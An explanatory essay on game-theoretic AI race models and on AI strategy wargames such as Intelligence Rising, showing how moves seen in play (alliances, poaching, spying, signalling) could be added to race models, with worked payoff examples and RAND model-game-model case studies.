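# From Moves in AI Strategy Games to Structure in AI Race Models

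## Two-player race models and the games people play about AI

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which developers or states compete to build a powerful AI first, usually by sacrificing some safety. Most such models have two players, who each decide only how fast, or how carefully, to develop. The models give exact answers, but only about these few choices. An AI strategy game is an exercise in which people play states, companies or officials and decide what to do as AI advances. These games don't give exact answers, but their players keep coming up with choices that nobody had listed in advance, such as forming blocs, trading favours, seizing laboratories, hiding research, breaking agreements and attacking whoever is ahead.

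Modellers can learn from those choices by writing them into a race model as new players, actions, payoffs or rules about who knows what and when. No published study appears to cover every step from coded transcripts of AI games to a revised race model, so anyone attempting this has to piece the method together.

The race models draw on older work than the games do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which presents one of the newest race models, builds on economic research on patent races that began in 1979. The loser of a patent race loses little besides the patent. AI race models add a shared risk of disaster, which rises as the players go faster and harms the careful player as well as the reckless one.

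### The base example

In this invented example, two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. It illustrates how the parts of a model fit together, and its numbers are not estimates about real AI.

A and B are the *players*, who make the choices in the model. Each has two *actions*, holding back (developing at the slower, safer pace) or racing. A *payoff* is the number a player attaches to an outcome. Here the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The *information structure* is who knows what, and when. A and B both know all the numbers, and each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

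If both players hold back, there is no disaster and each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 50. If only one races, the probability of disaster is 0.2. In the remaining 80% of cases, the racer wins nine times out of ten, so the racer's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 and the other player's is 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8. If both race, the probability of disaster is 0.4 and each wins half of the remaining cases, so each has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. Each cell in the table lists A's payoff first.

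| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 8 | 30, 30 |

If A expects B to hold back, racing gives A 72 and holding back gives 50, so A races. If A expects B to race, racing gives A 30 and holding back gives 8, so A still races. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way. Both therefore race and get 30 each, when each could have had 50 if both had held back.

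That pair of choices is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Even if A sees that the race is bad for both, A would still go from 30 to 8 by stopping alone. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses much the same setup, in which two countries choose once, at the same moment, between a baseline and an accelerated strategy. In that version, the country that comes second still gets something because it can adopt the technology the first one built.

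The game is a dilemma only while the risk of disaster from one racer stays below about 44%. Above that, a lone racer's 90% of the surviving value is less than the 50 each player gets when both hold back. If the risk is 50% with one racer and 70% with two, a lone racer gets 45, a player who holds back against a racer gets 5, and two racers get 15 each. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both equilibria, because a player who switched alone would drop from 50 to 45 in the first case and from 15 to 5 in the second. Which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. If the risk with two racers rises to 95%, a mutual race gives each player only 2.5, so holding back is better whatever the rival does.

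So the same two players with the same two actions can be stuck in a race, unsure of each other, or safe and not racing. Much of the work on AI races is about finding the boundaries between these conditions.

### Three race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report published in a journal in 2016, is the usual starting point. In its model, any number of teams, n, compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

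A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth the safety level times e. But the team also runs a slightly larger risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

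With two teams, full enmity and μ (the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting) set to 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team race reduces the risk to zero. Raising μ also makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, with an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams can run greater risks when they know more about capabilities.

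Thirteen years later, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applied the question to states and to a specific policy, a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race, with a safety level of 0.85, or pause, with a safety level of 1. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% risk from racing on their reading of surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses gives up only speed and can still win.

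Four quantities decide what the states do:

- the capability gap between them;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (coming second costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, in units where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which blurs the link between being ahead and winning.

A state's expected payoff is the sum of two parts. The first is its chance of winning times the value of a win, which is safe with probability s and causes damage C with probability 1 − s. The second is its chance of losing times the value of the rival's win, calculated the same way except that a safe loss is worth 1 − W. In Armstrong's model, the worst payoff was zero, which a team received after a disaster or, at full enmity, after a rival's victory. Here C can be far larger than anything at stake in the contest, so a state may fear the AI more than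 its rival.

Roussel and colleagues then ask when each state would rather pause if the other pauses, and when it would rather pause if the other races. The answers divide the possibilities into four "worlds". Both states pause in *Safe Harmony* and race in *Preemption*. In *Trust*, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful leader.

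By their formulas, two equally capable states with winner-takes-all stakes and σ at 0.1 are in Preemption while C is below about 1.6, in Trust from there to about 8.9, and in Safe Harmony beyond that. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the two borders to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is worth less when nobody can be sure it will win. If σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, Subversion holds for C between about 1.4 and 3.6. The base example, which scores a disaster the same as a defeat, corresponds to a C of zero and a W of one, well inside Preemption.

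This is why people can reach opposite conclusions about the same two superpowers without either side making a logical error. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. That can be right if C is large but wrong if it is small. The value that matters is governments' own estimate of C, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. Their evidence is indirect. Open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes show that concern has grown, but none measures what a government would give up to avoid losing control.

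Both of these models treat the race as a single decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let it unfold over time. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it can then strike at any moment. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, never falls as the firm's distance above the threshold grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

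Until then, each firm earns a steady flow of profit. Its own capability raises that flow at a rate α, and the rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits.

Two patterns of behaviour organize the results. In the racing pattern both firms go at full speed always. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other and on the threshold move forward together at the speed of safety, g. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Whether either pattern is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number that sums up how much danger a race from the threshold would bring. There are two cutoffs:

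- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot pace together for good;
- from there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If both firms race instead of pacing, capability grows faster by 1 − g, and each unit of joint growth adds α − β to the growth of profit. When the danger is below the lower cutoff, which equals this extra profit growth, racing together is better than pacing together, so the firms have no reason to cooperate on pacing. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. Slowing down alone gives the leader temporary safety but is worthwhile only when the danger exceeds the value of the growth it gives up, (1 − g)α.

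Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, in the middle region. With their discount rate of 3, pacing forever from a tie is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit and racing is worth about 0.345, so both firms prefer to pace. But if one firm is slightly ahead and its rival races no matter what, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing again, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. Because racing from the start gives the leader slightly more, the race continues even though both firms would rather stop it.

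Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium remains even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can develop.

The three-part pattern also appeared when the disaster risks in the base example rose, and again across Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. The much simpler game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has it too. If players there can only be always safe or always unsafe, unsafe development is the sole equilibrium when the disaster risk for an unsafe player is below about 0.52, and safe development is the sole equilibrium above about 0.92. Between those values there are two equilibria. These models work quite differently, but in all of them a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma,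 and over a wide range of risks the difficulty is that each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### What the players cannot do

Set side by side, the three models differ in almost everything except how little their players can choose.

| Model | Players | What a player chooses | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | A safety level, once | Enmity, number of teams, who knows what |
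| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Race or pause, once | Capability gap, winner's advantage, cost of lost control |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | A speed, at every moment | Speed of safety research, hazard, effect of capability on profit |

A player in these models cannot:

- join another player and act with it as one, or bring in a third party;
- pay a rival to slow down, in money, chips or anything else;
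- take over another player, as a government might nationalize a lab;
- choose what to publish and what to keep secret;
- sign an agreement, and so cannot break one either;
- damage a rival's data centres, steal its work or hire away its staff.

Some of these need a qualification. Firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time, so one can abandon pacing, and the prospect that the other will then race forever can help deter both from doing so. This is a kind of betrayal and a kind of punishment, though firms can carry out either only by changing speed. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which internal capabilities stay hidden for a while, which makes pacing harder to sustain, but neither firm chooses the length of the delay. Firms have even fewer choices in an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where each advances at a constant speed and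 decides only when to stop permanently.

Making a race longer does not by itself give players more options. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used a race of many rounds in which each developer chooses to be SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. One strategy is to start SAFE and then copy the other player's last move. Developers who cut corners also risk being found out and losing that round's payoff, but no player can spend money to raise the probability of detection or take steps to lower it.

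The effects of the other missing moves are also often in the model already, as numbers that no player controls. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams into joint projects. Their equations show that this sensible advice would help, but no team in the model can follow it. Someone outside the model has to lower e or n and solve it again. The model can't show whether rival teams would agree to merge, who would propose it or what the others would do in the meantime.

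Models are meant to leave things out, and none of these authors mistook two firms or two states for the whole world. A two-action race can be solved by hand, and its table shows at a glance what drives the result. But solving a model can only select from the actions the modeller listed at the start. If the action that would settle the matter in real life isn't on that list, the solution can't include it.

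### How a free-form strategy game works

The best-documented strategy game about AI is *Intelligence Rising*, which Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) first conceived. According to CSER's page for the game, one of its purposes is to study how people in government and company policy teams think about adversarial interactions over AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators from 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a typical session lasts four to five hours and has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

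The early form of the game was the most open. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In the unstructured version, people chose their own roles, such as president, general, head of a company, academic, or EU or UN official. A game ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, players first negotiated with each other, then took private actions, then public ones. A facilitator ran the game and decided what each action achieved, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. Some results went only to the team concerned, and the rest appeared in a "world update" at the start of the next turn. A debrief after the last turn revealed whatever had stayed hidden.

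A free-form action is a move that players describe in their own words instead of picking it from a list. In an invented example, the head of a company that has fallen behind writes, in the private phase, that the company will offer the leading company's twelve best engineers triple pay to switch. The facilitator gives the offer a 60% chance of success and draws a number, and the offer succeeds. The company hears that nine engineers have come over. Everyone else learns a turn later that the leading company's next system is late, and the leading company has to guess why. The offer has changed who is likely to win, but neither "hold back" nor "race" describes it.

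The moves that Avin and colleagues recorded go well beyond speed and safety. Players lobbied governments, taxed technology companies or broke them up, spied on rivals, bought firms for their intellectual property, negotiated over data and hardware, and interfered with other players' digital systems. Several of these moves are unavailable to a player in a race model.

The format makes such moves likely for several reasons. Players have a goal and an obstacle but no list of moves to choose from, so most people start looking for a way round the obstacle. They can talk before committing to anything, which naturally leads to offers and threats. They are also competing with other people, and each new move calls for a response. Avin and colleagues encouraged less obvious moves too, with a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening.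 They draw on Edward Parson, who sees role-play as suited to problems in which many parties' decisions interact and the set of possible choices is "ambiguous or poorly known". In a race model, the modeller has to treat that set as known before calculating anything.

Having human players is not enough to bring this about. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people also played companies in a race, but they could choose only SAFE or UNSAFE. This design can show how often people take an action the modeller already had in mind, but the data cannot include anything else the participants might have thought of doing.

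When players may try anything, the outcome depends heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works, as Avin and colleagues acknowledge. If poaching engineers succeeds in one game and fails in another, the reason may be that different people ran them. The researchers also found it hard to identify patterns across games that had so little in common, which was part of why they moved to a semi-structured version. In that version, eight players fill set roles in the American and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent. Research follows a fixed tree of technologies, and dice rolls determine whether a project succeeds. Players still negotiate and take public and secret actions, so they keep much of their freedom outside research.

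There is some reason to take the moves seriously as guides to behaviour. Avin and colleagues cite experiments on real conflicts in which experts and novices alike did badly when they only imagined what each side would decide, while groups who acted out the roles came much closer. The researchers could check the answers because those conflicts had already happened, which nobody can yet do for a race to build superintelligence. A move in a game is good evidence that a person with that role's goals can think of it and would try it. But neither the move nor the facilitator's ruling settles how likely a real government or company is to do the same, or whether it would work.

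## Two RAND projects in which a game changed the model

Defence researchers have the same trouble with fixed lists of actions. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* points it out in computer models of how conflicts escalate. In studies of a crisis in Korea and of war in space, RAND, an American non-profit research organization, has used games to find out what its models lacked. Neither project was about AI, but both went from a formal model to human players and then back to the model.

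### A crisis in Korea

Davis (2017), in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis*, describes a cycle with four steps:

1. Analysts write down what they already know as a model. For the Korean crisis, they built it from theory.
2. They design a game around the matters on which the model may be too narrow. In this case, those were the options that leaders would consider, the criteria they would use to judge them, and what they would be uncertain about.
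3. People play the game, which in this case happened in Seoul.
4. The analysts compare the play with the model and revise the model. The Seoul game confirmed much of Davis's model but also exposed shortcomings, and the team added further options and considerations.

The revised model can then be the starting point for another game, and Davis planned further cycles.

The three matters in the second step correspond to parts of a race model. Options are actions, criteria determine payoffs, and uncertainty belongs to the information structure. A new option adds a row or column to the payoff table. A new consideration changes the payoffs already in the table, which can change the result just as much. Suppose that player A in the base example is a government whose allies would punish it for racing, reducing its payoff from racing by 25. Racing then gives A 47 instead of 72 if B holds back, and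 5 instead of 30 if B races. Holding back still gives A 50 and 8 in those two cases, so A now holds back whatever B does. B, who has no such allies, still races, and A ends up with 8.

A government can have many kinds of options in a real crisis. *Deterrence and Stability for the Korean Peninsula*, a collaboration between RAND and the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, treats the threat of punishment as only one way to influence an adversary. A government can also offer rewards or compromises, reassure the other side, make an attack less likely to succeed, or strike now to restore its credibility. The study also warns that leaders may have no settled objectives and may misread each other badly.

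Davis (2016), in *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary*, recommends keeping several simple models of an adversary's reasoning because best estimates of it have often been wrong. Davis (2022), in *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, applies this to the model-game-model cycle by examining many scenarios under different assumptions about the opponent. The chapter links games to a conceptual model and a highly simplified computational one, which analysts can revise after a game much more easily than a large simulation.

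Davis recommends the cycle when a model already contains a lot of knowledge but may not cover everything that real decision-makers have to consider. Other approaches are better when no good initial model exists, when the main aim is to find radically new ideas, or when the people affected must help build the model from the start.

AI races meet the first condition, since modellers have several worked-out models to start from. The second condition is harder to meet. A game designed around a race model will direct players' attention to speed and safety, so they may never think of poaching a rival's engineers. The unstructured role-plays that Avin and colleagues ran are better suited to finding such moves. A modeller could use open games like these to collect moves and a more focused game to check how the revised model handles them.

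### Conflict in space

RAND began its space model in 2014 to study how investments in space by the United States and a competitor might play out, according to *Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict* (Triezenberg, Langeland and Downing, 2022). *Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) describes how a RAND team used a game to test a model of this kind. The team had drafted the decisions by which a country could escalate or calm a conflict. Programming the model to examine thousands of cases would be expensive, so the team first wanted to know whether the draft matched human behaviour. It designed a short manual game in which subject-matter experts managed a conflict that could easily spread into space, and watched what they did.

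This was almost certainly the model in Bonnie Triezenberg's 2017 dissertation, *Deterring Space War*. Triezenberg's ExpertFile profile also lists a paper from the same month on a game-theoretic model of space war, with Bartels among its authors. Both use prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risks when they are satisfied with their position and take risks when they are not. The model applies this separately to different national interests, so a government can be satisfied about one and dissatisfied about another. In the first results, deterrence held over a wider range of military imbalances than a model of purely rational states would predict.

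The team expected players to become more aggressive when they felt at a disadvantage. Bartels reports that players did so repeatedly because they worried they needed to "appear strong". This is encouraging but not a strict test, because the observers already knew what they were looking for and Bartels does not say how often players behaved otherwise.

The players' stated motive also suggests that the prediction could be right for a reason the model did not contain. In prospect theory, a dissatisfied player takes risks even if nobody is watching. A player who escalates to appear strong is trying to influence what somebody else believes. Both would attack openly, but only the dissatisfied player has much reason to attack in secret.

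The surprise in the game supports the same conclusion. Players took some actions to signal their intentions rather than for any operational effect. The model had no such actions, and Bartels writes that the team knew immediately that it had to include them. The omission is understandable, because a modeller who lists actions by what they destroy, protect or build has no reason to list one that affects only the opponent's beliefs.

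Adding a signal to the base example takes more than an extra row in the table. Suppose A can announce "I will hold back" before both players choose. In the original table the announcement is useless, because B does better by racing whether or not B believes it. It could matter in the more dangerous variant, where mutual restraint (50 each) and a mutual race (15 each) are both equilibria and a lone racer gets 45. If B believes A, B's best choice is to hold back too. But even if A secretly plans to race, A still wants B to hold back, because A then gets 45 instead of 15. A would therefore make the same announcement whether or not it was true, so B has little reason to trust it.

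A costly signal can be more convincing. Suppose both players expect a race, and A publicly shuts down a data centre, which lowers A's payoff by 32 whatever A does next. If A then races, A gets at most 45 − 32 = 13, which is less than the 15 A expected without the signal. If both players hold back, A gets 50 − 32 = 18. The shutdown therefore makes sense only if A intends to hold back and expects B to follow. If B reasons this way, B holds back and gets 50. A reduction of 20 would not work, because A could send the signal, race anyway and still get as much as 25. To include signals, the modeller has to add an earlier stage to the game and specify how much each signal lowers the sender's payoff and how the other player interprets it.

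Bartels does not explain how the team represented signals, and RAND was still working on the subject years later. In the talk *Exploring Space Deterrence*, Langeland (2019) presented a version in which each actor could make several moves over a long period. It was meant to help answer several questions, including whether messaging and deception can be an effective strategic tool.

By 2022, Triezenberg and colleagues had found that misperception made conflict less likely when a country mistook an equal opponent for a weaker one, or a weaker opponent for an equal. In other conditions, misperception was destabilizing or had no clear trend. They found no simple rule for when a country should reveal or conceal its offensive weapons, but they recommended that future work combine existing research on strategic messaging with a similar but simpler model.

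They wanted a simpler model because the complexity of their existing one made it difficult to tell which conditions led to which patterns of conflict. In many cases they had not found any correlation between the two. The existing model used sophisticated AI methods and gave them a richer picture of how investments might play out, but it was hard to learn from. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add moves to a race model, because a model with twenty extra moves might show that both players race without showing why.

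### What to do with a surprising move

Bartels sets out five steps for following up a game. Researchers should plan and budget for later studies before the game begins, look for topics in the moments that surprised players or designers, turn those topics into specific questions, choose a method that suits each question, and change as little as possible from one study to the next. The second step requires notes on both what people expected and what happened, since a surprise is a gap between the two. A surprise can reveal a gap in the model, as in the space game, or in the players' knowledge. In RAND's games about defending the Baltic states, for example, players kept discovering that the Russian border was so close to the capitals that NATO forces would have to be in place before an attack.

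Bartels distinguishes two kinds of question that a surprise can raise. *Confirmatory* questions are about whether the result reflects the real world or only the game's simplifications. *Exploratory* questions are about whether it would also occur with other actors, capabilities or circumstances. If a player in an AI strategy game poaches a rival's engineers, researchers doing a confirmatory study might examine how often real companies have tried this and what happened. In an exploratory study, they might rerun the game with three companies instead of two, or with laboratories in different countries, which would make it harder for staff to move.

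Finding poaching in five differently designed games would show that players think of it in many settings, but not that it works outside a game. Bartels warns that researchers who mistake exploratory results for confirmation may stop looking before they understand the problem. The Baltic studies went through both stages. RAND first compared games with different players and conditions, and more detailed studies of particular military capabilities came later.

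Researchers can use history to answer some questions that they cannot answer with another game. In the dissertation *A Need for Speed?*, Goirigolzarri (2019) used RAND's space model to study whether slow procurement puts a country at a disadvantage in space. Goirigolzarri used two historical cases, homemade bombs in Iraq and military aviation between the world wars, to decide which conditions to vary in the model. In Iraq, bombs costing as little as $265 threatened equipment worth half a million dollars, and insurgents could defeat expensive countermeasures with cheap changes to how they set the bombs off.

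Goirigolzarri decided against a wargame because it would be expensive and its results would depend on the players' experience and existing beliefs. A mathematical model can affordably cover far more conditions, but Goirigolzarri accepts that the model may be consistently wrong about human decisions.

Bartels's advice to change little is particularly hard to follow when a researcher moves from a game to a model, because a formula may have to replace a human decision-maker. If a modeller adds poaching to the base example and revises the disaster risks at the same time, nobody can tell which change altered the equilibrium. When several changes are unavoidable, Bartels asks researchers to document them openly.

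### SIGNAL and the uses of many games

The Korean and space studies used games mainly to find out what was missing from a model. In *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) wanted games to produce quantitative data. They argue that nuclear crises are too complicated to model from first principles and too rare to provide much historical data. Free-form games with expert players do not fill the gap well, because they are expensive to repeat and researchers have to code spoken or written actions by hand, which leaves room for bias. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose *experimental wargaming*, in which many people play the same tightly controlled game, so that researchers can change one condition and compare the results.

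Their first such game, SIGNAL, has three invented countries, two of them with nuclear weapons. Each round has two phases. In the first, players trade, negotiate and publicly set out the actions they might take and where. In the second, they take turns carrying out those actions or leaving them as threats. A player can therefore bluff but cannot launch an attack without first showing that it was possible. The designers included signalling from the start because theorists consider it important in nuclear deterrence, whereas RAND's space team learned from its players that signals were missing. SIGNAL can help measure how often people make threats and whether they carry them out.

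Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed 44 board games from four events between December 2018 and April 2019, and by the time of publication they had also collected about 500 games online. They assigned each round of the board games a "conflict class" based on what all the players did in it. One game might go from peace to a conventional threat, then to an exchange of conventional attacks, a single conventional attack and finally a nuclear exchange. The sequences suggested that fighting early in a game tends to keep the game in conflict. A modeller could therefore give the simulated countries a memory, so that they react to earlier rounds as well as the current one.

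That is a reasonable clue for building a model, though 44 games at four events is a fairly small sample, and the players recorded the data themselves while playing. Lakkaraju and colleagues want to measure how behaviour changes when one condition changes. They do not claim that people in SIGNAL behave like presidents or generals, and they treat the difference between experts and other players as something to test. For an AI race, a similar experiment could estimate how much more often people hold back when they can make public threats or promises. Like the experiment that limited its players to SAFE and UNSAFE, it could not reveal an action outside its rules.

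Even a listed action can disappear in the analysis. Each round of SIGNAL gets only one label, set by its highest-ranked action, and any attack outranks any threat. If one country threatens to use nuclear weapons while another makes a small conventional attack, the round counts as a conventional action and the nuclear threat does not appear in the sequence. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can hide lesser actions and advise choosing labels to suit the question. A researcher who wants to study signals in an AI strategy game would need to record them separately, even in rounds where a higher-ranked action occurs.

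## Which moves recur in AI strategy games

RAND's space team had already drafted its model when it watched people play, so it could tell which action the model lacked. Nobody has run such a test for an AI race. The nearest substitute is the record of *Intelligence Rising*, the largest published for an AI strategy game, which covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. It shows which kinds of move recur, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do.

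### How the 43 games worked

In the standard game, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its actions without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves them all together. Each team decides how to divide its research effort and chooses free-form "policy actions". It can keep either kind of decision secret.

The first tabletop version allowed each team only two policy actions per turn. A government that used one to spy on a rival and the other to open talks had none left for regulating its own companies. Each move therefore meant giving up another, even when it needed no money. The base example has no such tradeoff, because A makes a single choice and has nothing else to do.

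Each team has numerical scores for its budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. The facilitator uses these numbers to decide whether a policy action succeeds, and successful actions can change them. A team can therefore use a turn to become stronger instead of trying to win.

The designers revised the game when the pandemic forced them to move it online. They reduced the technology tree to two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is *radically transformative AI*, the game's term for AI that would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. The designers also added "concerns", which are harmful side effects of AI applications that players can try to reduce. They gave each team formal victory conditions and added conditions under which all teams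 lose. Players therefore have roughly the same incentives as in a race model, with a prize for winning and a disaster that everyone shares.

The facilitators still had to make many decisions on the spot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they resolved the nationalization of a company and judged whether an advanced AI system was safe, rulings that can decide a game.

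### Who played

Thirty-eight of the games were for existing groups, including seven think tanks or NGOs, seven university courses and four AI companies. These games usually had 8 to 12 participants, most often in teams of two or three. The other five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in AI risk, and had 20 to 60 participants each.

Most groups knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 games, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count at least 39 games with some expert participants and say that expert participation makes the players' actions more realistic. That is plausible for moves that depend on technical knowledge, such as restricting a rival's access to chips, but less clear for a decision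 to go to war, about which an AI researcher may know no more than anyone else.

The groups also heard about the game largely by word of mouth, so they came from a fairly small social world. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight entirely online. None of the in-person games was in China, although China is one of the states that teams typically represent. When the team playing China offers or breaks an agreement, the move is mainly evidence of what people in Western AI circles expect of China.

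The facilitators also found that participants tended to be more creative in person, where teammates could argue about ideas face to face, than in video calls. Some moves could therefore be rare partly because many groups played by video call.

### How the facilitators reached their findings

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form, describing the main events in the early, middle, late and final stages and ranking eleven themes by prominence. The themes included agreements between states or companies, military actions or threats, espionage and cyber operations, and competition for research talent. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of the games.

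The study itself relied on the memories of three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had all helped create the game. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games and led the process:

1. Saeri and the facilitators agreed on three questions, one of which asked about recurring storylines, strategies and player behaviours.
2. Saeri gave each facilitator a document containing the forms from that person's own games.
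3. Each facilitator separately wrote a list of answers.
4. The three put their answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped similar ones together and agreed on a label for each group.

This is a sensible way to collect what experienced people have noticed, and writing the lists separately let each facilitator record something the others might have missed. But recollections can't be checked the way coded transcripts can. To code transcripts, a researcher defines a move, such as a broken agreement, then reads the record of every game and marks each passage that fits. Someone else can repeat the work and compare the results. If a game has no form, nobody can check whether it contained a broken agreement that the facilitator forgot.

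The memories were not independent either, because the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons from their games. All three could remember a pattern partly because one of them had pointed it out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the more basic problem that the same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper.

The frequencies are mostly given in words. "Most games" could mean 22 of the 43 or 40 of them, and a modeller would draw quite different conclusions from each. Frequencies are also harder to judge because each person saw only some of the games. Avin facilitated 20, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and some games had more than one facilitator. If a move occurred in 12 of Gruetzemacher's 15 games and in none of the others, it would seem almost universal to Gruetzemacher but would have occurred in only 28% of all the games. A group discussion might correct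 that impression or spread it to the other facilitators.

The record is therefore better for listing moves than for estimating their probabilities. A facilitator is unlikely to have imagined that a player nationalized a company, but could easily be wrong about whether this happened in a quarter of games or half.

### The recurring moves

The table lists patterns the facilitators reported, along with moves they included on the form or said needed a ruling. It also shows whether the base example contains anything similar.

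| In the games | In the base example |
|---|---|
| Technology companies race each other | Present: both players race |
| Companies stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally | No counterpart |
| Governments respond late to what companies have done | No counterpart |
| States or companies make agreements | No counterpart |
| Agreements come under strain | No counterpart |
| A state that is behind uses or threatens force | No counterpart |
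| Teams spy on each other and attack computer systems | No counterpart |
| Teams compete for research talent | No counterpart |
| A state nationalizes a company | No counterpart |
| An unexpected crisis changes the course of the game | Partial: a disaster can happen, but it ends the game |

The race dynamic is the only pattern with a full counterpart in race models, and it is also among the best supported. In a passage that Axios quotes, the game's developers write that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". Two-player race models seem to represent this central problem correctly, but they include almost none of what the teams did about it.

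A small addition to a model can require several new parts, as the companies' treatment of safety shows. In the base example, A learns whether B raced or held back once both have chosen, and neither player says anything beforehand. In the games, a company could talk to a government about safety while keeping its research decisions secret. To represent this, a modeller needs a government, a message and a choice that the government cannot see. The government must also be able to act on the message, for example by deciding whether to regulate, because otherwise the company has no reason to mislead it.

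A model needs several turns to represent late responses by governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that in most games the companies' progress outpaced the governments' ability to plan for it. Governments' policies were generally reactive, and even the forward-looking ones often did not look far enough ahead. This pattern is unsurprising because the designers had built the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments took the initiative. But the players also failed to change it, even after the same cycle of new capabilities and new problems had repeated several times in a game.

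Competition for talent matters because it can make a lead grow. When the designers created the game in 2019, they saw good researchers gathering at DeepMind, whose breakthroughs attracted others, and they built this into the game. Computing power has since become a dominant source of the same kind of advantage, as the best-funded companies buy up chips. The base example has no earlier periods that could affect the outcome, so a lone racer always has a nine in ten chance of winning. A model of talent or chips would let success in one period raise the chance of success in the next.

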